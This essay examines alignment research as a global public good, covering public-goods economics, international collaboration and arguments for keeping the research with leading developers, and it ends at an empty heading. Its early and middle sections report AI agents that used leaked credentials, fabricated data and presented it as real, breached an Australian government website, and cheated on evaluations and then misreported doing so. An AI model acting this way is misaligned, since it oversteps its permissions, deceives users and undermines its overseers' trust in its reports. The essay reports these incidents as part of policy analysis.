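# Alignment Research as a Global Public Good: The Case for International Collaboration and Its Obstacles

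## Alignment research, proprietary models and public goods

In July 2025 Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Security Institute, called alignment research "a global public good" and asked for "deep international collaboration" to make AI systems trustworthy, according to City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic*. He was marking the launch of the Alignment Project, an international fund for such research, which the institute announced on 30 July in *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025).

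The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that studies the risks of advanced AI and develops and tests ways to reduce them. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In July 2026 the prime minister placed it under the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

Hogarth's remark borrows terms from machine learning and public economics, and some of the disagreement about it is over what those terms cover.

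### Alignment and trustworthiness

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a similar aim, adding that AI should not cause harm along the way and that people should stay able to supervise and control it.

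The difficulty arises because developers train modern models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. In reinforcement learning, a common stage of training, the model attempts tasks, the developer's software scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. That behaviour is usually close to what the developer wants, but the two can differ. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing* explains that when a model takes a forbidden shortcut convincingly enough, it also receives the reward, and training then makes the shortcut more likely.

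In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour by its own models, which Forlini (2026) describes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. In one, a user asked a routine question about earnings figures in a California county. When the model could not find the figures, it used login credentials that someone had left exposed online, without permission, and still found nothing. It then invented the numbers and presented them as real data, making the task look successful. The user presumably wanted either the true figures or an admission that the model had failed to find them.

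Someone with access to the county's records could have caught that error. Alignment researchers worry more about work that no one can check, and AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones.

Trustworthiness is a broader property than alignment. An AI system is trustworthy when others have good evidence that it will behave as intended. If a developer built a perfectly aligned model but published nothing about how it had trained or tested it, a hospital or a foreign government would have no good reason to rely on it. OpenAI conceded something close to this when it released its incident reports. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* quotes the company as writing that decisions about AI development need evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". But OpenAI's reporting scheme is voluntary, and Forlini points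 out that the company can still keep incidents to itself.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests that simply asking the system does not work well. AISI gave several frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) cybersecurity exercises in which they had to hack their way to a hidden string of characters while staying within stated rules. A separate AI monitor then read the record of each attempt and flagged actions that broke the rules or fell outside the task.

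Every model tried to cheat some of the time, typically by searching the internet for the solution or attacking machines outside the exercise. When AISI asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote as they worked often contained nothing about the cheating either.

AISI does not claim that the models meant to deceive, and it allows that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. It treats its counts as a lower bound because the monitor misses cases. If a system's account of its own conduct is unreliable, whatever the reason, evidence of its trustworthiness has to come from records of what it did, tests, or examination of its internals.

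### Proprietary and open-weight models

How much of that evidence outsiders can gather depends on what they can access, especially the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, study its internal workings and alter it through further training.

A proprietary model is one whose developer keeps the weights and training details private. Users send requests to a service the developer controls and normally see only the answers. The developer can therefore monitor use, turn customers away or withdraw the model.

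An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. University and criminal groups alike can examine its internals without asking permission, and the developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation. An open-weight model is not necessarily fully open, since the developer may still withhold the training data.

The most powerful systems remain proprietary, and City AM reported in 2025 that even the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested leading companies' models without direct access to weights or training data. Open-weight models trail proprietary ones by some months. In cybersecurity, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as proprietary frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures cover only cybersecurity, and the lag in other domains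 may be longer or shorter.

### Public goods and who pays for them

In economics, whether something is a "public good" depends on two properties and has little to do with government ownership. A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others. It is excludable if it is practical to prevent others from using it. Combining these properties gives four kinds of good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this classification to AI and is the source of the examples below.

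| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an oil reserve | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| **Not rival** | Club good: a satellite network | Public good: a stable climate |

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and it is impractical to stop anyone from using it. A public good is global when its benefits reach people all over the world.

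A good's place in the table can change. A television broadcast is a public good for everyone within range of the transmitter until the broadcaster scrambles the signal and sells decoders. It then becomes a club good, which the supplier can withhold from outsiders even though one person's use leaves no less for others.

Nobody can be kept from benefiting from a public good, so everyone has a reason to let others pay for it, which economists call free-riding. When enough parties do this, less of the good is produced than they would all like. Blomquist and colleagues see the same pattern in AI safety. A company that spends money on safety bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to competitors and the public. A country that funds safety research is in a similar position relative to other countries.

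Free-riding does not always prevent a public good from being supplied. Blomquist and colleagues draw on the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, which described a "privileged group", where at least one member gains so much from the good that it would pay for all of it alone. If the good costs *C* and is worth *v* to that member, the member has reason to buy it whenever *v* is greater than *C*, whatever anyone else does, and the others benefit without paying.

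A party that pays for a public good alone will tend to buy the amount that suits its own needs, without counting the gains to everyone else, so supply can still fall short. That party also chooses what to buy. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might provide AI safety in this way, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests while keeping its technological lead. They add that several great powers doing this could push one another into a race.

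### How contributions add up

Whether free-riding does much damage also depends on how individual efforts combine. Write *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ for the efforts of *n* countries.

For some goods, the total supply is the sum of the contributions, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. Protection of the ozone layer is one example. Every tonne of chlorofluorocarbons (gases once common in aerosols and refrigerators) that a country keeps out of the air helps by roughly the same amount, wherever the country is. Small contributors make a difference, but each is tempted to leave the job to the others.

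The supply of a best-shot good depends on the single most successful contributor, so it equals max(*x*₁, … *x*ₙ). For example, once somebody had discovered a smallpox vaccine, every country could use the knowledge. Ten mediocre attempts do not add up to one that works, which is an argument for concentrating money and talent. The argument is weaker when nobody can tell in advance which attempt will succeed, because a funder then has reason to back several different ones.

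The supply of a weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The smallpox vaccine was a best-shot good, but eradicating the disease was a weakest-link one, because every country had to stay on guard as long as the virus was circulating in even one. With goods of this kind, it often makes sense for a rich country that has done its own part to spend money helping the countries that are behind.

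### Three candidates for "the good"

At least three things could be described as the global public good in alignment, and they belong in different cells of the table. Blomquist and colleagues discuss AI safety in general, which includes protection against misuse as well as alignment, but most of their analysis applies to alignment on its own.

One candidate for a public good is alignment knowledge, which includes the methods, results and negative findings that the research produces. This knowledge is non-rival, since laboratories in Toronto and Seoul can both use the same technique for detecting deception in a model with no loss to either. Once someone publishes the technique, it is also nearly impossible to exclude others from using it, so published alignment knowledge looks like a public good.

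A company that keeps a training method secret, or a government that classifies one, turns that knowledge into a club good, meaning that others can be excluded from using it. Blomquist and colleagues expect such restrictions to be temporary, because AI researchers have habitually posted their papers and code openly. They also observe that countries may want to keep safety tools private for a technological advantage. The habit of openness could also change. Even published knowledge is of limited use to people who lack the expertise to apply it, and that expertise is concentrated in a few institutions and regions.

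Alignment research needs specialised chips, money and trained people. These are private goods in the economist's sense, even when a government pays for them, because they are rival and excludable. For example, a chip running one experiment is not available for another, and its owner decides who may use it. Software for testing models, by contrast, can serve any number of users at once, so it is a club good if its owner restricts access and a public good if the owner releases it for anyone to use.

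The remaining candidate is the result people presumably care about most, a world in which the AI systems in use are safe. Like the stable climate in the table, it fits the definition of a public good best. One country's protection from AI accidents that spread across borders does not reduce any other country's, and there is no practical way to limit that protection to the countries that paid for it. But safety is distinct from research, because a published method protects nobody until developers apply it, and a single developer that ignores it could cause harm far outside its own country.

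The last point affects how separate efforts combine. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some safety advances, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification), may be best-shot goods. Safe deployment seems to them more like a weakest-link problem, in which every jurisdiction where people build or use AI needs some basic capacity for safety and monitoring. The world could therefore do well on alignment knowledge and still do badly on safety. Showing that one of these is a global public good does not automatically show that the others are.

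Hogarth spoke of research, so the remark is most naturally read as a claim about knowledge. That claim is true of published results, but for results that researchers keep secret, it is better understood as a statement of what ought to happen.

### Cooperation, coordination and collaboration

Hogarth's other phrase, "deep international collaboration", can also be read loosely or strictly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that scholars do not agree on the vocabulary and defines its own terms. Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them independently and in parallel, while collaboration means that they pursue shared goals jointly. Cooperation covers both.

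Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards beneficial uses but did no joint work on it. Their example of collaboration is a joint safety research and testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes.

Understood this way, Hogarth's request is demanding, and the economics of public goods does not fully justify it. If the good is alignment knowledge, two countries can both add to the supply by running separate programmes and publishing everything, without sharing a laboratory. The case for joint work needs further reasons, such as costs too large for one country, skills that no single country has, or the need for evidence that both sides will believe.

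## The case for doing alignment research together across countries

Hogarth's remark is two sentences long and gives no reasons. City AM printed it after reporting complaints that the leading companies resist full transparency and that the government has no real power over them. The UK government's press release of 30 July 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, omits the remark but includes similar statements by others. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called for "a co-ordinated global approach". Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, said that international coordination "isn't just valuable - it's necessary". The government added that solving alignment would maintain Britain's competitive edge, so it evidently expected a national benefit as well as a global one.

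Hogarth had chaired the institute, and the taskforce before it, since June 2023. His term was due to end on 9 December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). The government made Jade Leung vice-chair in September 2026, but the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), does not name a chair. Henry de Zoete has been the institute's director since August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

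### Who makes the case

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two reasons for going to work for a government in April 2024, after leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. The first was that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. Every existing approach had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and companies were under market pressure to put speed ahead of caution. He thought governments could help developers coordinate on safer choices. The second was that all safety work was short of people, and the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers.

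Both of these are reasons for doing safety work in government, and a single government could act on them alone. Irving's experience gives a reason for governments to work together. By June 2026 he had left AISI and cofounded Resolution, a nonprofit that does alignment research. Looking back, he said that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. Foreign officials took the findings of independent testing groups more seriously when AISI presented them alongside its own. He advised newer institutes to do some research of their own but not to test for every risk, and to combine their evidence with everyone else's.

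Irving's view of the problem had also become starker. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive in two or three years. In his view, the companies' plans for controlling it might work, but nobody had a strong argument that they would, because all the evidence came from models still below human level in important respects. He wanted governments to slow AI development immediately while researchers explored a wider range of approaches.

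Scientists had made a broader version of the case in Venice in September 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. This series brings together leading researchers from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, reproduces much of their statement in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists wrote that the global nature of the risks makes it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

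The scientists made three recommendations. States should agree on emergency measures and create an international body to bring their safety authorities together. Developers should have to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. States, philanthropists and companies should pay for independent research through Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would eventually grow to the equivalent of a third of spending on AI research and development. Only the last recommendation is about research, and the scientists wanted it alongside regulation.

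Blomquist and colleagues compared the main statements and found that several other bodies use the phrase "global public good" for different things. They read the Venice scientists as referring to safety protocols and verification methods. The Manhattan Declaration, which Bengio, Alondra Nelson and other experts put forward in the same month, applies the phrase to scientific understanding of AI. A 2024 working report, whose authors include scholars at Chinese universities, applies it to the ability to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body used it most broadly, also including institutions and the infrastructure that poorer countries need to develop AI. More recently, LawZero (2026), a nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, has said its mission is to provide trustworthy AI systems themselves "as a global public good".

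These differences matter once someone has to fund the work. A government that endorses the UN version may expect help with computing infrastructure, while one that endorses the Venice version should expect audits. Hogarth's version is among the narrowest because it covers only research. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that several layers of public goods are involved and do not choose between the versions.

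### Harm that crosses borders

The argument for collaboration begins with the claim that a misaligned system in one country can harm people in another. Australia experienced mild harm of this kind in 2026.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers testing a model's capabilities asked an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, to look into public spending on medicine. The agent could not get some of the information it requested. On 18 June it bypassed the restriction and gained access to the infrastructure behind a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

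*AI agent pronikl na australský vládní portál*, a report by the Czech broadcaster ČT24 based on Reuters, describes a breach of an Australian government website by OpenAI's models as probably the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August and told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. The models had reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI said that its models had taken actions it did not intend, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

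The damage seems to have been small. But Australia had no part in training the model, and 84 days passed before anyone told its government what had happened. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said on 5 December that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026). The Australian case suggests that an unreleased model can also pose a risk abroad, since this agent was part of an internal test.

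Australia has a reason to want alignment research to succeed because harm can cross borders, but that isn't necessarily a reason to take part in the research. Australia could instead regulate OpenAI or take it to court, and its government did warn of legal consequences. The case for sharing the research depends on what happens when each country decides for itself how much to spend.

### Why each country would pay too little

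Suppose a laboratory publishes a reliable way to train agents to stop when a website refuses them access. If OpenAI adopts the method, Australia is safer whether or not it helped pay for the research, so Australia has a reason to free-ride.

To illustrate how large the resulting shortfall could be, suppose ten countries all benefit from the total amount of research, *G*, regardless of who pays for it. Each unit of research costs 1, and each country gains 2√*G*, so each extra unit adds less benefit than the one before.

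One more unit is worth about 1/√*G* to each country (the derivative of 2√*G*). A country acting alone will keep paying for units until that value falls to the unit cost of 1, which happens at *G* = 1. If another country has already paid for that much, the first country will pay nothing.

If the countries acted together, they would count the benefit to all ten, so one more unit would be worth 10/√*G*. That equals its cost of 1 when *G* = 100. If they split the cost equally, each country would pay 10 and gain 20, for a net gain of 10, compared with an average net gain of 1.9 when they act separately.

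Such an agreement is hard to keep. If one country secretly withheld its 10 units, total research would fall to 90 and its own benefit would drop from 20 to about 19, so it would save 10 and lose only about 1. Every country faces the same temptation, so a promise to contribute is worth little unless the others can tell when a country breaks it and respond.

Total research rises if one country has much more at stake. If one large country gains 10√*G* while the other nine still gain 2√*G* each, the large country funds 25 units by itself. Another unit would then be worth only 0.2 to each small country, so the nine pay nothing. This is what Olson called a "privileged group", and it produces 25 times as much research as ten equal countries would produce separately.

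This is still far too little, because the ten countries together value one more unit at 14/√*G*, which makes the joint optimum 196. They could share the cost by each paying half of its benefit, so the large country would pay 70 and each of the others 14. Every country would be better off than before, with the large country's net gain rising from 25 to 70 and each small country's from 10 to 14.

| | Ten equal countries | One large country, nine small |
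|---|---|---|
| Research if each acts alone | 1 | 25 |
| Research they would choose together | 100 | 196 |
| Combined net gain if each acts alone | 19 | 115 |
| Combined net gain together | 100 | 196 |
| Share of joint spending that must produce research for pooling to pay off | 19% | 59% |

The last row allows for waste. International programmes have overheads, such as committees and national quotas for contracts, so some of the money never reaches a researcher. If only a fraction *e* of joint spending turns into research, and the countries set their budget with that in mind, the combined net gain falls to 100*e* for the equal countries and 196*e* for the unequal ones. Ten equal countries could waste four-fifths of the money and still do slightly better than they would apart. The joint programme has to be much more efficient to be worthwhile for the unequal countries, because one large country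 would already pay for a good deal of research. If the United States would fund most alignment research regardless, the case for a joint programme therefore depends heavily on how well it would be run.

The size of the gap depends on the formula. If each country gained ln *G* instead of 2√*G*, ten equal countries would still stop at 1 when deciding separately but would choose only 10 when deciding together. The direction of the result is more robust, because countries will spend less separately than they would want to spend together as long as research anywhere benefits everyone and countries care about their own gains.

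Real countries do not behave quite as the example predicts. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the British government had put £360 million behind AISI, while its American counterpart would receive about $10 million that year. Britain might have been expected to let the United States pay, since most of the leading developers are not based in Britain. The figures cover different periods and omit what American companies spend on their own safety teams, but they suggest that a government may pay for reasons the example leaves out, such as gaining influence or expertise of its own.

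The example supports an agreement on funding. Ten countries could meet it by each spending 10 units at home and publishing the results. The case for doing the research jointly is a separate argument, based on trust.

### Results that other countries will believe

"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created AISI, said in an article carried by The Indian Express. Countries may feel the same way about each other. If only American researchers designed the test that certified American models as safe, officials in Beijing would have reason to wonder what it left out. They would have similar doubts about a test designed only by British researchers.

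To address this problem, the Venice scientists asked for international teams to develop verification methods and try to break them. Gardels quotes their hope that such methods would let one state check another's claims about safety, including its declarations of large training runs. Each state would need to be confident that the method caught violations and did not leak its secrets. A country would have better grounds for that confidence if it had helped to attack the method and failed to defeat it than if it had only read a description of it.

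One government's independent testing can already persuade a fairly wide audience. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from public release because of its hacking abilities, and Britain's AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for testing. AISI released its findings within six days, and security experts widely cited them. But experts in allied countries were probably inclined to trust it anyway. A rival government is harder to convince, and joint testing among allies might not help.

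The argument from trust also applies to only part of alignment research. Anyone qualified can check a mathematical proof, whoever wrote it, and researchers with a suitable model can repeat an experiment on a new training method. Joint authorship adds most when outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, as when a test requires access to a proprietary model or could contain a hidden flaw that would benefit the country that designed the test. Trust is therefore a good reason to do testing and verification jointly, but a weaker reason to collaborate on other alignment research.

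### Discovery and adoption

The worked example also assumes that contributions add up, which is doubtful for discovery. If finding a reliable alignment method is a best-shot good, one well-funded country or company might find one alone, and nine smaller efforts might add nothing.

Additional teams can still help if they try different ideas. Suppose each of ten ideas has a one in ten chance of working. If ten teams all pursue the same idea, their combined chance is still only 10 per cent, because the idea either works or it does not. If they pursue ten independent ideas, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real ideas are less independent than this, since many share assumptions that could be false.

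In 2026, Irving described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as all relying on some mixture of training models to have good character, using AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and monitoring them closely. The companies' plans differ in the details, but a discovery that undermined one might well undermine all of them. Resolution is betting on less crowded areas, including learning theory, complexity theory and philosophy. Irving also values negative results, because proof that a method cannot work gives companies reason to stop relying on it.

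Discovery is a real but limited reason to work across countries. Funders should not all back the same idea, and researchers should publish their failures as well as their successes, but neither requires anyone to move to a joint laboratory.

Adoption, unlike discovery, is closer to a weakest-link good. In September 2026, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said of AI risks that "no country can tackle them alone", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. That is truer of adoption than of discovery, because a single country might find an alignment method but cannot make everybody else use it.

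The number of parties that have to adopt a method depends on the risk. Few are involved at the frontier. Irving thought that agreement among fewer than ten people, mostly heads of companies and political leaders, could substantially slow development. Open-weight models involve many more parties, including anyone who might retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

Some failures of adoption have little to do with research. OpenAI sent its email 84 days after its agent breached the Medicare website. The company took 54 days to notice what the agent had done, and better monitoring might have shortened that. It took another 30 days to send the email, and no advance in alignment would have made it write sooner.

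Collaboration can help directly, however, where a country or developer lacks the expertise to apply a known method, such as when richer countries train staff or share testing software. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food all developed nationally or regionally before they became international. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979, for instance, led to US reforms that later contributed to international standards. On this view, countries can start with what they can do at home, and good practice will spread.

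The precedent is only partly reassuring, because accidents drove much of that progress. Irving argues that alignment may not allow developers to learn from accidents in the same way. When an attempt to build a more capable model fails, the developer gets a weak model and tries again, but a serious enough alignment failure might be impossible to reverse. If that is right, it is dangerous to wait for national practices to spread to the weakest participant after each accident.

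### From open publication to a joint laboratory

Advocates have proposed several ways of working together, and they differ mainly in how much each country must give up.

Open publication is the least demanding form of collaboration, because researchers can post their methods and results without a treaty. It lets other countries use existing research but does not increase the amount, because each country still decides alone what to fund. Shared priorities, such as those in the Singapore Consensus of 2025, can reduce duplication while each country keeps control of its own funding.

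Bilateral agreements go further. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes a May 2026 agreement between Britain and Australia under which AISI and a new Australian institute would carry out joint research, share what they learned about AI capabilities and exchange staff. AISI already had similar arrangements with bodies in other major economies. Staff exchanges could plausibly spread the practical knowledge that papers leave out. But the Medicare breach came a month after the agreement, and OpenAI itself did not discover it until August, so the two governments could hardly have shared information about it before then.

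Pooled grants put money from several sources into one programme. The Alignment Project is one example, and its backers include Canadian public bodies, British funding agencies, companies and charities. The Venice scientists' proposed funds would do the same on a far larger scale. Researchers can stay at their own universities, and funders can deliberately back a range of ideas. Pooling also makes it easier to see who has paid, which discourages funders from withholding their contributions.

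The most ambitious proposal is a joint laboratory. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes one called the AI Safety Project, modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would bring together leading researchers and engineers, give them computing power and access to advanced models, and possibly work alongside AI companies' own safety teams. Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI helped write the paper, along with academics.

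Little of this existed when Ho and colleagues wrote. They thought Britain's planned Foundation Model Taskforce might grow into a multilateral research effort. It instead became AISI, a national institute with foreign partners. Canada, China, France, India, Japan, Singapore and other countries have set up their own institutes.

The comparison with CERN has a weakness. CERN owns the accelerators its physicists use, but the equivalent equipment in alignment research is a frontier model, which usually belongs to a company. Ho and colleagues recognised that their project might struggle to get adequate access to models. All outside researchers have this problem, but a joint laboratory would have a lot more money tied up in work that depends on access.

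They also doubted that it would be worth drawing safety researchers away from the leading developers. Experienced alignment researchers are scarce. Inside a company, they can study a model before its release and apply their findings to the next round of training. In an international laboratory, they might spend months negotiating for access to an older version. If discovery is a best-shot good, moving the best researchers away from the best equipment could make everyone worse off.

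Irving replies that companies already employ many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than in a government team with few senior people. He has said that a mass departure from companies would probably be bad. He was also uncomfortable that safety work inside a company speeds up general AI progress, an effect that moving elsewhere might reduce. Nearly everyone he consulted before joining AISI agreed with his choice, though he chose whom to ask.

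The reply is persuasive for a few moves into government, where Irving's own experience is relevant, but less so for a laboratory on the scale of CERN, which would need hundreds of people and would have to hire many of its senior staff from companies. New researchers could meet some of this need. The Alignment Project invites applications from fields as different as computer science and cognitive science, and several of its backers want to attract people who have never worked on alignment. But newcomers need to learn from experienced colleagues, and a joint laboratory would be competing for those same people. Pooled grants largely avoid this problem because they can pay for a newcomer's work without requiring anyone to leave a developer.

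## The case for keeping alignment research with the leading developers and their home countries

Some people think the leading AI companies are the best place for alignment research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a prominent defender of this view. He also thinks, as do some American officials and strategists, that the United States is ahead in AI and should guard its lead. Someone could hold either view without the other, because where research is best done is a separate question from who should have the strongest models.

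### Working on the newest models

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He had not wanted this earlier because, as he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant extent, and he says working on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

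If he is right, researchers who can study only old models may work on problems that newer models no longer have, or miss problems that have just appeared. A developer's staff have early access to new models and a say in how the company trains the next one. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is revising its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks to improve alignment. Before adopting a major new algorithm, the company assesses whether it would make models harder to monitor. Only the developer can take these steps with its own models, though outsiders could suggest them.

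Companies can also redirect people quickly. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and in November it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Few public bodies could find that many qualified people at short notice.

The argument is most convincing for research on behaviour that appears only in capable models, such as deceiving a supervisor. It is weaker for mathematical theory, which does not require a model. It also weakens with time. AISI estimated that open-weight models were only four to seven months behind proprietary ones in cybersecurity, so in 2027 outsiders should be able to download models comparable to the proprietary ones of September 2026.

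### What the market pays for

Amodei (2026) also thinks that competition can reward safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. Once a company publishes a safety technique, its rivals can adopt it. Good practices also attract staff. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers.

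Companies may fund safety research even if others can free-ride on it, because the research can help them increase sales and attract recruits. How much they fund depends on how much of the benefit they can capture.

In the earlier example of ten equal countries, *G* units of research were worth 20√*G* to all the countries combined, and the best amount was 100 units. Suppose instead that a company does the research and captures a share *s* of that benefit through sales. Another unit of research earns it 10*s*/√*G*, so it stops when *G* = 100*s*². If it captures half the benefit, it pays for 25 units, a quarter of the best amount. If it captures a tenth, it pays for one unit, the same as one country acting alone.

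Nobody knows the real share, and it probably varies with the kind of research. Customers who catch an agent inventing earnings figures can switch to another supplier, but they cannot easily tell whether the developer's methods will still work on a model far more capable than its supervisors, and they would bear only a small part of the harm if those methods failed. So the market probably pays for a lot of work on making today's products reliable and much less on preventing a catastrophe.

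Amodei's recruitment evidence also comes mostly from his own experience. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice but points out that applicants want to seem a good cultural fit for Anthropic, so they may exaggerate how much a safety practice influenced them.

Competition can also work against safety, and Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he writes that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Competition could have both effects, since a company might compete on safety when that helps sell its product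 and cut back when safety work would delay the next one.

A further difficulty, which Amodei acknowledges, is that a company has more influence on its rivals' practices when it is ahead, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### A national lead as time for safety

American officials often describe their lead over China as too small to risk. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". When Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

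Those remarks treat the lead as valuable in itself and don't suggest using any of it for safety. If every month counts towards winning, spending one on alignment shrinks the lead.

Other people want a lead partly because it could be used to improve safety. In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, proposed extending the American lead "to buy more time to manage risks" and to gain leverage in negotiations. Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Anthropic argued in a 2026 policy essay that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". To do so, they would have to stop Chinese companies from evading export controls on chips and from distilling American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic added that a lead of this size would make it easier to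 engage Chinese experts on safety.

Amodei's concern is also about power. In a February 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compared very powerful AI to a country of 10 million people, each as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in any field. A state that had it could speed up its economy and science and would probably gain in intelligence and defence. He says authoritarian states must not have it first.

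The safety version of the argument is that a lead gives developers time for safety work. Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead of China, and its developers need *S* extra months of safety work before they can build some dangerous model responsibly. If China continues at the same speed and *S* is less than *L*, the American developers can take the extra months and still finish first.

By Amodei's own figures, the American lead may be too short for the extra alignment work he wants. He hopes for "an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. But he also thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even one extra year would use up a 12-month lead. This may be why Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24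 months. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the gap between the two periods is much larger. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. No plausible American lead is that long, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

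The subtraction may be too pessimistic, because China might slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They can distill American models, use efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and buy training data months later at a much lower price.

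This estimate is based partly on computing power. The top American developers have roughly 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress calculates that Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by distilling American models. If American companies held new models back for another six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would reduce the American lead more, though they probably wouldn't eliminate it.

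ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce, and Chinese developers may find other ways to catch up. But if the estimate is roughly right, the United States can be more cautious than Sacks suggests.

None of this is yet a reason to keep alignment research at home. A country guards its lead by protecting its chips, model weights and training secrets. If a Chinese developer adopted an American method for detecting deception, its models would become safer, and the American lead would not shrink unless the method also made those models more capable.

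A rival might not take the time to use the method. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush out their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best ones internal for months. The publisher would lose little if a rival ignored its work, but it would be worse if a rival applied the method badly, wrongly concluded that a model was safe and gave it more freedom. Training and joint testing would reduce that danger more than secrecy would, since a rival without the method might deploy the model anyway.

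It is also uncertain whether a lead would make safety talks easier. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

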